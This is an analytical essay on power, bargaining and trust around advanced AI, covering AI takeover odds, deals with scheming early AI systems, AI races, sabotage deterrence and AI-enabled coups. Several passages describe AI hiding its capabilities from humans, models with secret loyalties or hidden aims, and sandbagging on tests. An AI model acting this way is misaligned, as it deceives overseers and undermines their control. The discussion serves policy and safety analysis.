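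Saklakov assumes that every takeover succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing and a successful one had no downside, the AI would need about a 51 per cent chance of success to make the attempt worthwhile. If the chance of a shutdown fell to 0.1 per cent per period, it would need about 92 per cent. Doubt about winning can therefore restrain an AI just as it restrains a general planning a coup, and humans can increase the effect by threatening the AI less, for example by promising not to shut it down. But that promise would also prevent them from switching off a faulty system, and few people would make it to an AI whose aims they did not understand.

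### When humans have nothing left to offer

Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AI systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". Mohseni examines that case with a model in which humans and AI divide the world's resources. Humans in the model want to live at least as well as they did before AI, which takes a quarter of the total if AI makes the resources they hold four times as productive. An AI with no concern for humans would leave them that much only if it would lose more than a quarter of its output without their cooperation. A more powerful AI would leave them the same share if it needed them just as much, but would leave them nothing if it did not need them.

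Humans may also be able to threaten damage. Suppose an AI would lose 10 per cent of its output without human help, and humans could destroy another 20 per cent of what it could produce. The total of 30 per cent exceeds the quarter that humans need, so a bargain is possible. If the AI's potential output grew tenfold while the damage humans could do stayed the same, that damage would fall to 2 per cent of output, and the total of 12 per cent would no longer be enough.

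After that, Mohseni argues, only the AI's concern for human welfare can keep people as well off as before. If its goals are insatiable, it must give human welfare nearly all the weight in its decisions as its capability grows. If humans need a quarter of the resources, that weight must be at least 28 per cent at a capability of 1 and 98 per cent at a capability of 100. The exact figures depend on the units he uses, but the required weight rises with capability in any units.

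The model also undermines the idea of a veil between humans and AI. If people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system has a reason to hide its abilities, even if it means them no harm. An AI might then know roughly how strong it is while humans remained uncertain. Humans would want a rule that protected the weaker side, but the AI would know that it did not need one.

Mohseni's argument assumes that AI will stop needing humans, which may not happen if the economy keeps creating new tasks for people. The writer Matthew Barnett replies that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that people would lose nothing if the AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. He thinks this is unlikely if the AI has insatiable goals, since it could outbid people for land and energy without violence. Growth could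 also make people so cheap to support that a modest concern for them would be enough, provided that their needs shrank as fast as the AI's demand for resources grew.

Some people would have more bargaining power than others. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group controls something the AI cannot obtain elsewhere, such as its chips. That group stays better off than before AI until the AI is nearly independent, while everyone else has to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier. The controllers of advanced AI are the most likely to be in that group, so they could make a bargain that protected them but not the public.

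### Offers to AI that may not last

*Making deals with early schemers* proposes bargains with AI systems that secretly have aims of their own but are still too weak to take over. In exchange for help in making later systems safe, a company would give money to a foundation devoted to the AI's interests. Such an AI has reason to doubt its future, since its developers will probably replace it with a stronger system whose aims may be different. One commenter suggests deliberately increasing this uncertainty by changing the training data between generations, so that an early system could not count on its successors to share its goals.

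The same commenter thinks such deals would take few resources. If an AI values resources logarithmically and has a 10 per cent chance of gaining Forethought's 10,000 units, a guaranteed 2.5 units would be worth as much to it as that chance. If it values every unit equally, the guaranteed amount would have to be about 1,000 units.

The fundamental difficulty, according to *Making deals with early schemers*, is getting the AI to believe that the company will pay. A commenter on *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* objects that technology companies have no authority to negotiate for their government or for humanity, and expects a government that took the risk seriously to take an "extremely grim view" of anyone who tried. An AI that understood this would have reason to doubt even a sincere offer.

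## Why fear of losing can lead to seizing power first

Good's rule relies on the stronger side to behave well because it may one day be weak. But someone who fears becoming weak can also try to prevent it. If a controller of advanced AI expects a coup, a hostile successor or a faster rival, his uncertainty gives him a selfish motive to support rules that protect whoever loses, but also to take power before anybody else can.

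### Distrust between equals

Hume thought that people of roughly equal strength have reason to accept rules of justice. Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), had expected equality to lead to war wherever no government stands above everyone. Even the weakest man can kill the strongest by plotting or finding allies, so everybody can hope to win and nobody is safe. Some people enjoy conquest, and those who would be content with what they have cannot be sure which people do. Hobbes concluded that no way for a man to protect himself was "so reasonable as anticipation", by which he meant mastering others until nobody else could endanger him.

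The economist Thomas Schelling described a modern version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), under the heading "The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack". A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling was concerned with nuclear powers, and asked whether a temptation to strike first that is too weak to cause an attack by itself could grow as each side thinks about what the other is thinking.

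### How much trust waiting requires

Suppose two people run an AI project together, and each can wait or try to take it over. If both wait, they share control equally. If only one tries, he wins everything with probability *f*, which is above one half because surprise helps him. If both try, each wins half the time. With square-root utility, winning everything is worth 1, losing everything is worth 0, and having half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71.

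Let *q* be the chance that the other person waits. If he does, waiting is better than seizing by 0.71 − *f*. If he seizes, waiting is worse by *f* − 0.5, because it leaves a person with 1 − *f* instead of 0.5. Waiting therefore pays when *q*(0.71 − *f*) is greater than (1 − *q*)(*f* − 0.5), which simplifies to:

*q* > (*f* − 0.5) / 0.21

When surprise gives a 60 per cent chance of winning, waiting is the better choice only if each person is at least about 48 per cent confident that the other will wait. When the chance is 65 per cent, the confidence required rises to 72 per cent. Above a 71 per cent chance, seizing power is the better choice even for someone who trusts his partner completely.

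Fighting usually harms both sides. If any attempt to seize power takes a further 0.1 from each person's utility, the 0.21 in the formula becomes 0.31, and each needs less trust in the other. This loss helps only by making an unprovoked attack less attractive, because a person who is sure that the other will attack suffers it whether or not they attack too.

| First mover's chance of winning | Trust needed, square-root utility | Trust needed if fighting costs each side 0.1 | Trust needed, logarithmic utility, no cost |
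|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| 60% | 48% | 33% | 24% |
| 65% | 72% | 49% | 35% |
| 70% | 97% | 65% | 47% |
| 80% | no amount is enough | 98% | 71% |
| 90% | no amount is enough | no amount is enough | 94% |

The last column uses Forethought's prize of 10,000 units for the winner and 1 unit for the loser. Half the prize gives a person with logarithmic utility 92 per cent of the value of total victory, so he has little to gain by attacking. A person with linear utility should always attack if surprise gives him any advantage. So the people who most want a fair rule are also the least tempted to seize power.

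A minority of people who would seize power whatever happened can lead peaceful people to attack too. Suppose two peaceful people each think there is a 30 per cent chance that the other belongs to that minority. When *f* is 60 per cent, a 70 per cent chance that the other is peaceful is enough for both to wait. When *f* is 65 per cent, they need a 72 per cent chance, so both attack, although neither wanted to.

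Mercy towards losers also has a drawback, because it makes a failed attempt to seize power less harmful to whoever makes it. If the winner lets the loser keep 4 per cent of the prize, the trust needed at *f* = 60 per cent rises from 48 to 67 per cent. Mercy also makes being attacked less frightening, but that effect is smaller in this example. The Soviet custom of sparing defeated leaders after 1953 may therefore have both encouraged the plotters who removed Khrushchev and protected him after his defeat.

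### When each side has slightly different information

So far both people know the same odds, but two directors of an AI project might have different private estimates of what its newest model can do. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, 2010) studies this kind of difference. It distinguishes a predatory motive, attacking because the other side will not attack, from a preemptive motive, attacking because the other side might. In its model, when both sides know the same facts, larger stocks of weapons only make peace easier to keep. When their information differs slightly, adding weapons can make peace harder to keep, because each side has more to fear from a surprise attack.

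Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993) proved a general result for games like the one above. If each player sees the stakes with a small private error, he waits only if waiting would be best for someone who thought the other player equally likely to wait or attack. With square-root utility and no loss from fighting, waiting meets this condition only if a surprise attack has less than about a 60 per cent chance of winning. If the stakes were common knowledge, peace would be possible up to a 71 per cent chance.

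Chassang and Padró i Miquel also find that unequal strength can help keep the peace when the two sides have different information. A weak side has little hope of winning by surprise, so a strong side has less reason to fear an attack. This finding is awkward for impartial rules, because the inequality that calms both sides also gives the stronger one reason to think it needs little protection.

### Rulers who expel their partners

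In *The Enemy Within* (2011), the political scientist Philip Roessler found this fear in sub-Saharan African regimes, from independence to 2005, where several factions shared control of the army and police. No faction could be sure that the others would not use their soldiers to take over, so each took precautions that alarmed the rest. Rulers often ended up expelling a rival's whole ethnic group from government, which made a coup less likely but a civil war more likely. They were also more likely to expel groups that had helped them take power than other groups in the government.

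Laurent-Désiré Kabila came to power in the Congo in 1997 with the help of Rwandan troops, and a Rwandan officer became his army's chief of staff. In July 1998 Kabila dismissed the officer and ordered the foreign troops home. Within days he faced a new war, which he survived only because Angola, Zimbabwe and Namibia sent soldiers.

Such rulers could see that they might lose power, and they risked a civil war to avoid a coup. A leader may prefer an enemy outside the capital to one in his cabinet. Roessler's cases come from weak states whose courts could not restrain anyone, and former conspirators may have been more dangerous than other partners. Even so, the cases suggest that fear of insiders can destroy a power-sharing agreement before anyone has broken it.

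### "An AGI dictatorship"

The best evidence of this kind from AI comes from emails between OpenAI's founders that became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a May 2015 message from the court record in which Sam Altman told Musk that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. In February 2016, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told colleagues that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the lab won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

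OpenAI's founders answered this fear by starting a competitor. They also meant to restrain themselves, and in November 2015 Altman planned for the bylaws to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk wrote in April 2016 that they had created OpenAI to keep AI from falling under the control of any one company or person.

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders had decided that they needed billions of dollars, and therefore a company that could attract investors. In emails and messages published by OpenAI (2024), Musk's liaison reported that Musk was fairly firm on owning 50 to 60 per cent. Musk himself wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people. He was not comfortable with less than about a quarter of the influence on the larger board.

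On 20 September Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, wrote to Musk and Altman. They said they shared Musk's fear that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship". They therefore opposed any company structure that would let Musk become a dictator, since the founders could choose one that ruled this out. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they worried that he would change his mind as the company came closer to building it. They also rejected his argument that they could protect themselves by leaving, since by then the company would matter far more than any individual. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and that discussions were over.

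In the same email, they explained why they had nearly agreed. They had not seriously considered what success would mean, because doing so "seemed so hubristic", and they had let the prospect of money in two or three years distract them from the question of control. They had been uncertain about their future all along but began to act on that uncertainty only when they imagined winning. They were also suspicious of Altman and asked him why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

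Fear that one company would dominate AI led Musk to help found OpenAI. He left its board in February 2018, after telling the others that they were on a path of certain failure relative to Google. OpenAI says he told them that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one himself. The same fear led him to found xAI in 2023.

At the 2026 trial, Altman testified that when the founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, Musk suggested passing it to his children. Altman also said Musk had promised to give up control after the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman was defending himself against Musk, and OpenAI chose which emails to publish. But the court's copy of the September email matches OpenAI's, and it records what the founders feared before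 anyone had sued.

At trial, Musk claimed that OpenAI had broken its promise to remain a charity, and OpenAI claimed that he had sued because he could not have control. On 18 May an advisory jury of nine took two hours to find that he had filed too late, and the judge adopted its verdict, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury therefore never had to decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* points out. Mondaq also reported that competition claims, OpenAI's counterclaims and a court-ordered mediation were still pending in the autumn, and that Musk had not yet filed the appeal he had announced. A separate competition case that his companies brought in Texas is due for trial on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

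### What rivals do when they learn who is ahead

The founders did not know how close DeepMind was to success. Would they have taken fewer risks if they had known? Emery, Park and Trager modeled this question in a 2022 draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and published the study as *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024).

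Two developers differ in capability, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a developer down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The better performer is more likely to win, and the more decisive the race, the more a small lead helps. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster for both developers. Hostility, also between 0 and 1, measures how much a developer would lose if its rival won without a disaster.

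Suppose hostility is 0.9 and the two developers know they are exactly equal. The draft's equations then give the following results:

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Safety each chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 0.74 | 26% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.22 | 78% |

If a tiny lead guaranteed victory, the leader would choose a safety level equal to its capability lead divided by the level of hostility. With hostility at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 would produce a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.09 would produce only 0.1.

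Developers that learn they are far apart therefore relax and invest in safety, while those that learn they are close cut corners. In the draft's main simulation, making everyone's capability public raises the risk of disaster when decisiveness is above about 6 and lowers it below that. Developers are never worse off when none of them knows even its own capability, but real developers usually have some idea of theirs.

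When one side is far ahead, both sides can see who will probably win. Knowing this can make the race safer, but it also leaves them less to gain from a deal, so a fair agreement can be harder to reach.

The leading American AI companies are close together and know it, because Epoch AI publishes their models' scores. This would be dangerous if a small lead were decisive, but so far it has not been, because followers have kept catching up. If automated research made leads harder to close, seeing these scores would push developers towards cutting corners.

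A laggard does not always gamble on a risky technology. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related study of states, finds that a lagging state that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use one until it has caught up.

### Sabotage as deterrence

A state that is falling behind can also try to stop the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks (head of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) argue that states will use this threat to deter one another from trying to dominate with AI. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried anyway, its rivals would first spy on the project, then secretly damage its training runs, then openly attack its power supply or computers, and finally bomb its data centres. They recommend that governments make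 these steps clear in advance and build data centres far from cities.

In the worked example, a credible threat of sabotage lowers *f*. A state gains less by starting a project that would probably not survive long enough to become decisive. The main attraction of this threat is that neither side has to trust the other.

Nuclear deterrence, though, threatens a response to an attack that everyone can see. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, and a government may not recognize the decisive system until it already exists. So it risks either acting too late or attacking an ordinary commercial project. A leader who knows his rivals face these risks may hide his best systems, spread them over many sites or move faster, which makes them more nervous. The threat of sabotage can therefore lead to the surprise attacks it is meant to prevent. It is more likely to work if both sides can agree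 on what would count as a bid for dominance, but in late 2026 Washington and Beijing had not publicly settled even what would follow a warning about an AI incident.

### Showing restraint

The leader can also try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not engage in "trampling", which means using powerful AI to threaten their survival. The United States would have a selfish motive for this, since a frightened rival might start a war that would do great damage even to the winner. Patell and Guest compare this with the Cold War, when the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable instead of to win a war.

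Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. Patell and Guest reply that this ignores the possibility of deliberately earning trust. They suggest that a government could send costly signals, such as public promises that would damage its reputation if broken. It could also create "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible to trample other countries. One option is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave.

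A government's promise to stay peaceful may be hard to trust for two reasons. First, a loss that would restrain a government today may seem trivial once AI has made it far richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could pretend to be peaceful until it had won and then break its word. Second, a sincere government may change its aims, or voters may replace it. Sutskever and Brockman had the second worry about Musk in 2017. They accepted that he did not want to control AGI but doubted that he would feel the same once he could.

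Rivals are easier to reassure when they are uncertain who will gain control. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 30 per cent chance that the Americans would then trample its interests. Multiplied together, these give a 6 per cent risk. If the government would start a preventive war only when the risk was above 5 per cent, the Americans would need to lower the last estimate only from 30 to 25 per cent. If the government were certain that the Americans would get a decisive advantage, they would have to lower that estimate to 5 per cent.

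Rivals may also expect to catch up eventually, so the restraint has to last only until they do. But if private companies build the systems, a promise from the government alone may not reassure rivals. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go as evidence of American state power, although a company, DeepMind, had built the program.

Even if the United States were certain to finish first, it would still want to avoid a preventive war. When the odds are very uneven, restraint is therefore a better prospect than a deal to share power, though restraint would give the weaker country survival but not a fair share.

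### Conditions for rules and for seizure

In 2017, fear led OpenAI's founders to race Google, but it also led Sutskever and Brockman to insist on limits on one another's power, even if that meant losing Musk, a rich partner. Musk could not go ahead with OpenAI without their consent, and they had his demands in writing, so they could refuse before he had any power to misuse. They had no similar way to block Hassabis, who ran Google's DeepMind, and racing was the only protection they could arrange by themselves.

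Conditions among AI companies favour rules for now. No company can eliminate its rivals while governments and courts have authority over it, and the lead changes often, so a sudden move gains little. But companies have mostly responded to the fear of losing by building faster, because racing is legal and requires no one else's agreement.

A seizure of power is more likely in a small group that controls a very capable AI. One member could prepare in secret and act within hours, perhaps with systems that obeyed only him. This would push *f* far above the levels in the table at which waiting makes sense. The other members would know this and might act first, as Beria's colleagues did.

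War between nuclear powers would be so destructive that a surprise attack is worth trying only if it offers an enormous advantage. That changes if one side believes that AI could protect it from retaliation, or that its rival is about to gain such protection. A state that expects to lose its deterrent soon has a reason to attack before that happens.

In all three settings, the temptation to move first is likely to grow as AI becomes more capable. A rule that only divides the prize does not reduce that temptation, and it works only if people trust one another to wait. People need less trust under a rule that makes sudden moves harder, such as one that requires several people to approve any use of the most capable system and lets each of them see the others' instructions to it. Such a rule would be easiest to adopt while nobody thinks they could win by surprise, though it also seems least urgent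 then.

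## How advanced AI could free rulers from the need to compromise

A rule that several people must approve an order restrains a leader only as long as he needs those people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials, taxpayers and informants, all of whom can refuse, desert or do the job badly. In August 1991, when hardliners in Moscow tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within a day.

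Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this dependence may have done more than elections to keep states roughly in line with what people want. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services, and it cannot harm the population they come from too much.

A ruler's need for supporters restrains him separately from uncertainty about his future, because even a ruler who is certain of staying in power has to satisfy the people who work for him. But those people are usually also the ones who can remove him. Insiders carried out about two thirds of the forced removals that Svolik counted. If AI did their work, they would lose much of their power to remove him, which would take away one of his main reasons to want rules that protect a fallen leader.

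### Railways and mass armies

According to an old argument, governments that needed millions of ordinary men to fight had to offer them something in return, such as votes, schools or pensions. If so, political rights would depend partly on military technology. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested whether technology determined the size of armies. They compared 443 years between 1600 and 2000 in which one of thirteen great powers was at war.

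Before railways, an army had to carry its food in wagons or take it from the land it crossed, so an army of millions would soon have starved. France first made major military use of railways in 1859. After that year, the great powers' wartime armies were on average about 2 million men larger. The share of the population in uniform rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth century. Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. After 1970, when precise long-range missiles were becoming practical, the share in uniform fell by about as much as it had risen.

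The French Revolution, which many historians credit with inventing the mass army, had no clear effect across the thirteen countries. Most of them adopted universal conscription only after railways had made large armies possible. Austria did so in 1868, Russia in 1874 and Britain in 1916. Prussia, which adopted it in 1813, is the main exception. The evidence for the decline after 1970 is weaker because the great powers have fought few wars since then.

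Onorato and colleagues found that democracies put a larger share of their people in uniform, by about 1.3 percentage points, after allowing for wealth, population and other differences. This is consistent with an exchange of rights for service, but it does not show which came first, and the study did not test whether rulers granted rights in order to fill their armies. Many countries also became democratic in the decades when armies were shrinking, which counts against a strict version of the argument. Rights may survive a reduced need for soldiers while the state still needs its people as workers and taxpayers, but advanced AI could remove several of these needs at once.

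### Supporters who never refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes in detail how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, including a democracy. The AI it considers would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. No such AI existed when the report was published. Forethought estimated that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system.

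The simplest danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader, which could happen without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's examples, a military buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

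If a ruler needs ten commanders to carry out an illegal order, and each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying regardless of what the others do, the chance that all ten obey is about 35 per cent. If ten copies of one AI system command the units instead, and he is 90 per cent sure that this system will obey, his chance of success is close to 90 per cent, because copies that receive the same order will tend to act alike. Human commanders also watch one another, so obedience and refusal can both spread. But a ruler can never be sure which will spread, and this doubt restrains him.

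Loyal machines would also change which ruling groups can stay together. In Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model, three members with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 will expel a fourth whose strength is 10. If AI forces raised his strength to 13, he could expel all three. The three can foresee this, so they have a reason to remove him before the new forces arrive. Dictators who now choose loyal officials over competent ones could also use AI that is both loyal and competent.

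A leader could keep the loyalty of his AI secret. A chief executive whose AI systems already did most of the company's research could order them to make the next generation loyal to him. That generation could make its successors loyal to him too, until some of them were running a country's weapons. Researchers have already trained models that hide their real aims until a particular moment. In April 2025 Forethought judged that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that a company's own staff would probably notice anyone putting it into an important model. But automating the research would remove those staff.

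Alternatively, a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to hack the army's machines, or to design and build a private force of drones in secret. They would not need to control most of the country's forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest of the army out of the way. A private drone force could work even if the state had not automated its own army.

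In 2023, OpenAI's employees got their chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave. If AI had been doing most of the work, their threat would have been much weaker, and the outcome would have depended more on who controlled the systems. The employees used their leverage to support a chief executive, but another time they might need it to stop one.

After a successful coup, the leader could also replace the people who helped him. If he could win with machines alone, he would not need the court that Myerson's autocrat sets up to attract supporters.

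### A state that does not need its citizens

A government could also come to need people less without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways a state depends on its citizens. Taxes on wages give a government a reason to keep its people educated and productive, but if AI does most of the work, tax revenue will come from AI companies instead. Police and soldiers can refuse orders, but machines that replace them might not. Officials and judges use some discretion in applying the law, and AI could take over much of the work of drafting and interpreting it.

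The nearest existing example is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from oil or another resource. Such a government taxes its people less and answers to them less. But it still has to share the money with the army and the most powerful families, who could otherwise overthrow it. AI could replace soldiers as well as taxpayers, so evidence from oil states may understate how far it could free rulers from the need to compromise.

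The usual remedies could make the problem worse. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens will rely for their living on a state that no longer depends on them. A country that insisted on human soldiers and officials might fall behind one that used AI instead. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that AI officials, if the government can control them, would not take bribes or build their own followings, which makes them attractive to any ruler who values control.

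Democratic politicians would still need votes after these changes. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, because protest and non-cooperation would no longer put much pressure on the winners between elections. They may be too pessimistic, since voters who still choose the government could protect many of their rights by law. But voters would then rely on rules alone, without the power to make the state stop working.

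A government that taxed a few AI companies instead of millions of workers would depend heavily on those companies, and their owners could use that dependence to bargain for protection. But the state could seize a handful of firms far more easily than it could force millions of people to work hard, so paying most of the taxes might also make the owners a target.

The change could also weaken courts, the protection a fallen ruler would need most. A former minister can hope that a human judge will apply the law even against his successor. He has less reason to hope so if the judge relies on an AI system that the successor's government runs.

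### Watching the population

The best evidence so far that AI can make a government more secure comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied local police purchases of facial recognition. The researchers used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

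"AI-tocracy" finds that places bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after an episode of unrest. Comparing places with more and less of the technology would not show whether it worked, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. The paper instead uses weather that makes protest more likely and is unrelated to past police spending. The same weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more AI. AI bought by other parts of local government made no such difference.

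Police forces that bought more of the technology later hired fewer people, and a larger share of the new hires had skilled desk jobs. This is an early, modest case of a government needing fewer people who might refuse an order. The AI companies that supplied the police gained too. Two years after their first contract with a police force in a place with recent unrest, they had produced about 49 per cent more software products, many for ordinary commercial customers. Such a company has a financial reason to help its government stay in power.

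Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their records of unrest come from news reports, so some of the apparent calm could be due to better censorship. Most dictators also have more to fear from insiders, who remove far more of them than popular uprisings do. Xi Jinping has one of the world's largest surveillance systems, yet by late 2026 he was still expelling senior officials and generals in record numbers, so either the surveillance does not show him whom he can trust or it keeps exposing people he distrusts.

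Surveillance is also spreading outside dictatorships. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including number-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, a predictive policing platform in China and a facial-recognition system in Russia. The researchers found the same features that help authoritarian rule in both democracies and dictatorships, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ sharply between types of government. Police drew on personal data that other agencies had collected, the law left gaps, and users ignored the procedures meant to keep a human in charge.

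Sania and colleagues relied on public documents and did not measure how much any system strengthened a government. But their comparison suggests that an elected leader who wanted to watch his opponents might inherit most of the equipment from predecessors who had bought it to catch thieves.

### What a ruler would still not know

A ruler with an AI army could worry less about his generals, but he would have to worry about whose orders the army really followed. If he had ten human commanders, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of betraying him, the chance that all ten would do so is one in ten billion. Ten copies of one AI system with the same individual chance would tend to act alike, so partial betrayals would be rarer, but the chance that all ten would betray him would be about 10 per cent.

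Removing this doubt could be worth a lot to a ruler. In Forethought's model with logarithmic utility, a ruler who holds 10,000 units but sees a 5 per cent chance that his AI will hand them to somebody else, leaving him with 1, values his position at about 6,310 units. He would give up as much as 3,690 to be certain. That gives him a strong selfish motive to fund inspections, though not necessarily to accept limits on himself. To check that the AI obeys him, he needs inspectors who can examine its training data and code. Everyone else needs such inspectors to check that it obeys the law, so even a ruler with bad intentions may want his country to have good ones.

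Governments already worry that they may not stay in control of the AI they use. The appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's action against Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon feared changes to Claude. But the Pentagon had not sought rules that would bind it and its suppliers equally.

The ruler would also depend on whoever developed his AI. A model falls behind its rivals within months, so a stolen or purchased copy would soon lose its value and he would keep needing new ones. The developer, in turn, would need the state's permission and protection. As long as each can hurt the other, they have a reason to bargain, much like a dictator and allies who can still rebel. The ruler would lose that reason if AI could do the research without the developer's staff, because he could then seize the company without having to persuade them to stay.

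Better surveillance might also leave a ruler knowing less about what his people think. *Spirals of Delusion*, an August 2022 essay by Farrell, Newman and Wallace, argues that AI makes dictators more dangerous by distorting their decisions. MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized* quotes their claim that AI can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies". In a democracy, people harmed by a biased algorithm can protest, which may alert officials to the problem. In a dictatorship they keep quiet, so the bias stays in the data and the ruler sees his assumptions confirmed.

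They wrote this before chatbots came into wide use, and the argument does not apply equally to everything a government can observe. People find it easier to fake their opinions than their movements, purchases and contacts, so facial recognition may help the police find a crowd even if nobody in it will say what he thinks. But a leader also needs to know whether his army would fire on the crowd, and the Chinese results do not show that. Treisman found that frightened officials tell rulers what they want to hear. A ruler who replaced those officials with AI he had trained to agree with him would lose the few who still contradicted him.

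A leader's rivals would also have AI. If many military machines came from one design, they could share flaws, and a rival with better hacking tools might disable or capture a large part of the army at once. Human armies rarely change sides so quickly. Forethought adds that the AI might have aims of its own. If it did, a leader who used it to take power could then lose power to it.

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI is escaping the control of all states, including the most authoritarian. He bases this mainly on legal theory and on AI agents that run on decentralized computer networks. His claim is not yet true of the leading systems. In 2026, the American government had Anthropic restrict access to a new model, even though the government had no clear law to rely on.

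### Which dependence would go first

AI is unlikely to replace everyone a ruler needs at the same time. Watching people takes less advanced technology than fighting them, and a government can fund itself by taxing AI companies only once AI does much of the economy's work.

| People a ruler or company head needs | What could replace them | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Informants and watchers | Facial recognition and software that analyses personal data | Democracies and dictatorships both use it |
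| AI researchers | AI that develops better AI | Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, under human supervision |
| Officials | AI that drafts and carries out decisions | Agencies use AI, but people still run them |
| Soldiers | Fully autonomous robots and drones | No country has replaced its army |
| Taxpayers | Taxes on AI profits | No government relies mainly on them |

If this order holds, the heads of AI companies could stop needing their staff before presidents stop needing soldiers. A company head would then be safer from a revolt like the one at OpenAI, but a government could still seize his company. A president might stop fearing resistance from his officials but still fear his generals and the companies that supply his AI. Foreign rivals with nuclear weapons would probably still threaten both the company head and the president after most domestic threats had gone.

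A war might change this order by pushing armies to automate early, and a group with exclusive access to very capable AI could skip several steps by building its own force. Because a coup needs only a small part of the army, generals could also lose their power to resist long before the army was fully automated.

The person who held the passwords to the most capable systems would be more certain of staying in power, but his colleagues would become easier to replace. They would have to secure limits on his power before that happened.

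His colleagues might not notice in time, because each step can look like an ordinary improvement in efficiency and nobody has to announce when the remaining staff can no longer stop him. When Forethought wrote its account, no rule required companies to disclose what their internal systems could do. The voluntary American arrangement of June 2026 covers models that a company is about to release, not those it keeps for itself. A leader with a secretly loyal system could also have it perform badly on tests to hide its abilities.

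The leader could make the opposite mistake and feel secure too early. Pinochet and the Polish communists misjudged their positions even though their sources of information were far less flattering than AI could be. A ruler who believed that AI had made him safe would stop bargaining, even if the system was secretly loyal to its developer.

### AI that refuses to help

The most direct countermeasure is AI that refuses to help anyone seize power. Forethought recommends that developers train their systems to follow the law and to refuse to break a company's security or give other AI systems hidden loyalties. Outside experts should try to make the systems break these rules, and auditors should be able to inspect the training data and code. Security has to work against senior executives as well as ordinary staff. No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup.

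Forethought explicitly relies on the veil of ignorance here. Nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, so "even powerful leaders" have an interest in preventing a seizure. Its model of rivals shows how strong this interest could be. Suppose five leaders each have an equal chance of gaining control of 10,000 units, and the other four will be left with 1 unit each. With logarithmic utility, each leader values that gamble at about 6 units, while an equal division would give each of them 2,000. A leader would reject the division only if he thought his own chance was above about 83 per cent. With linear utility, he would reject it if he thought his chance was above 20 per cent.

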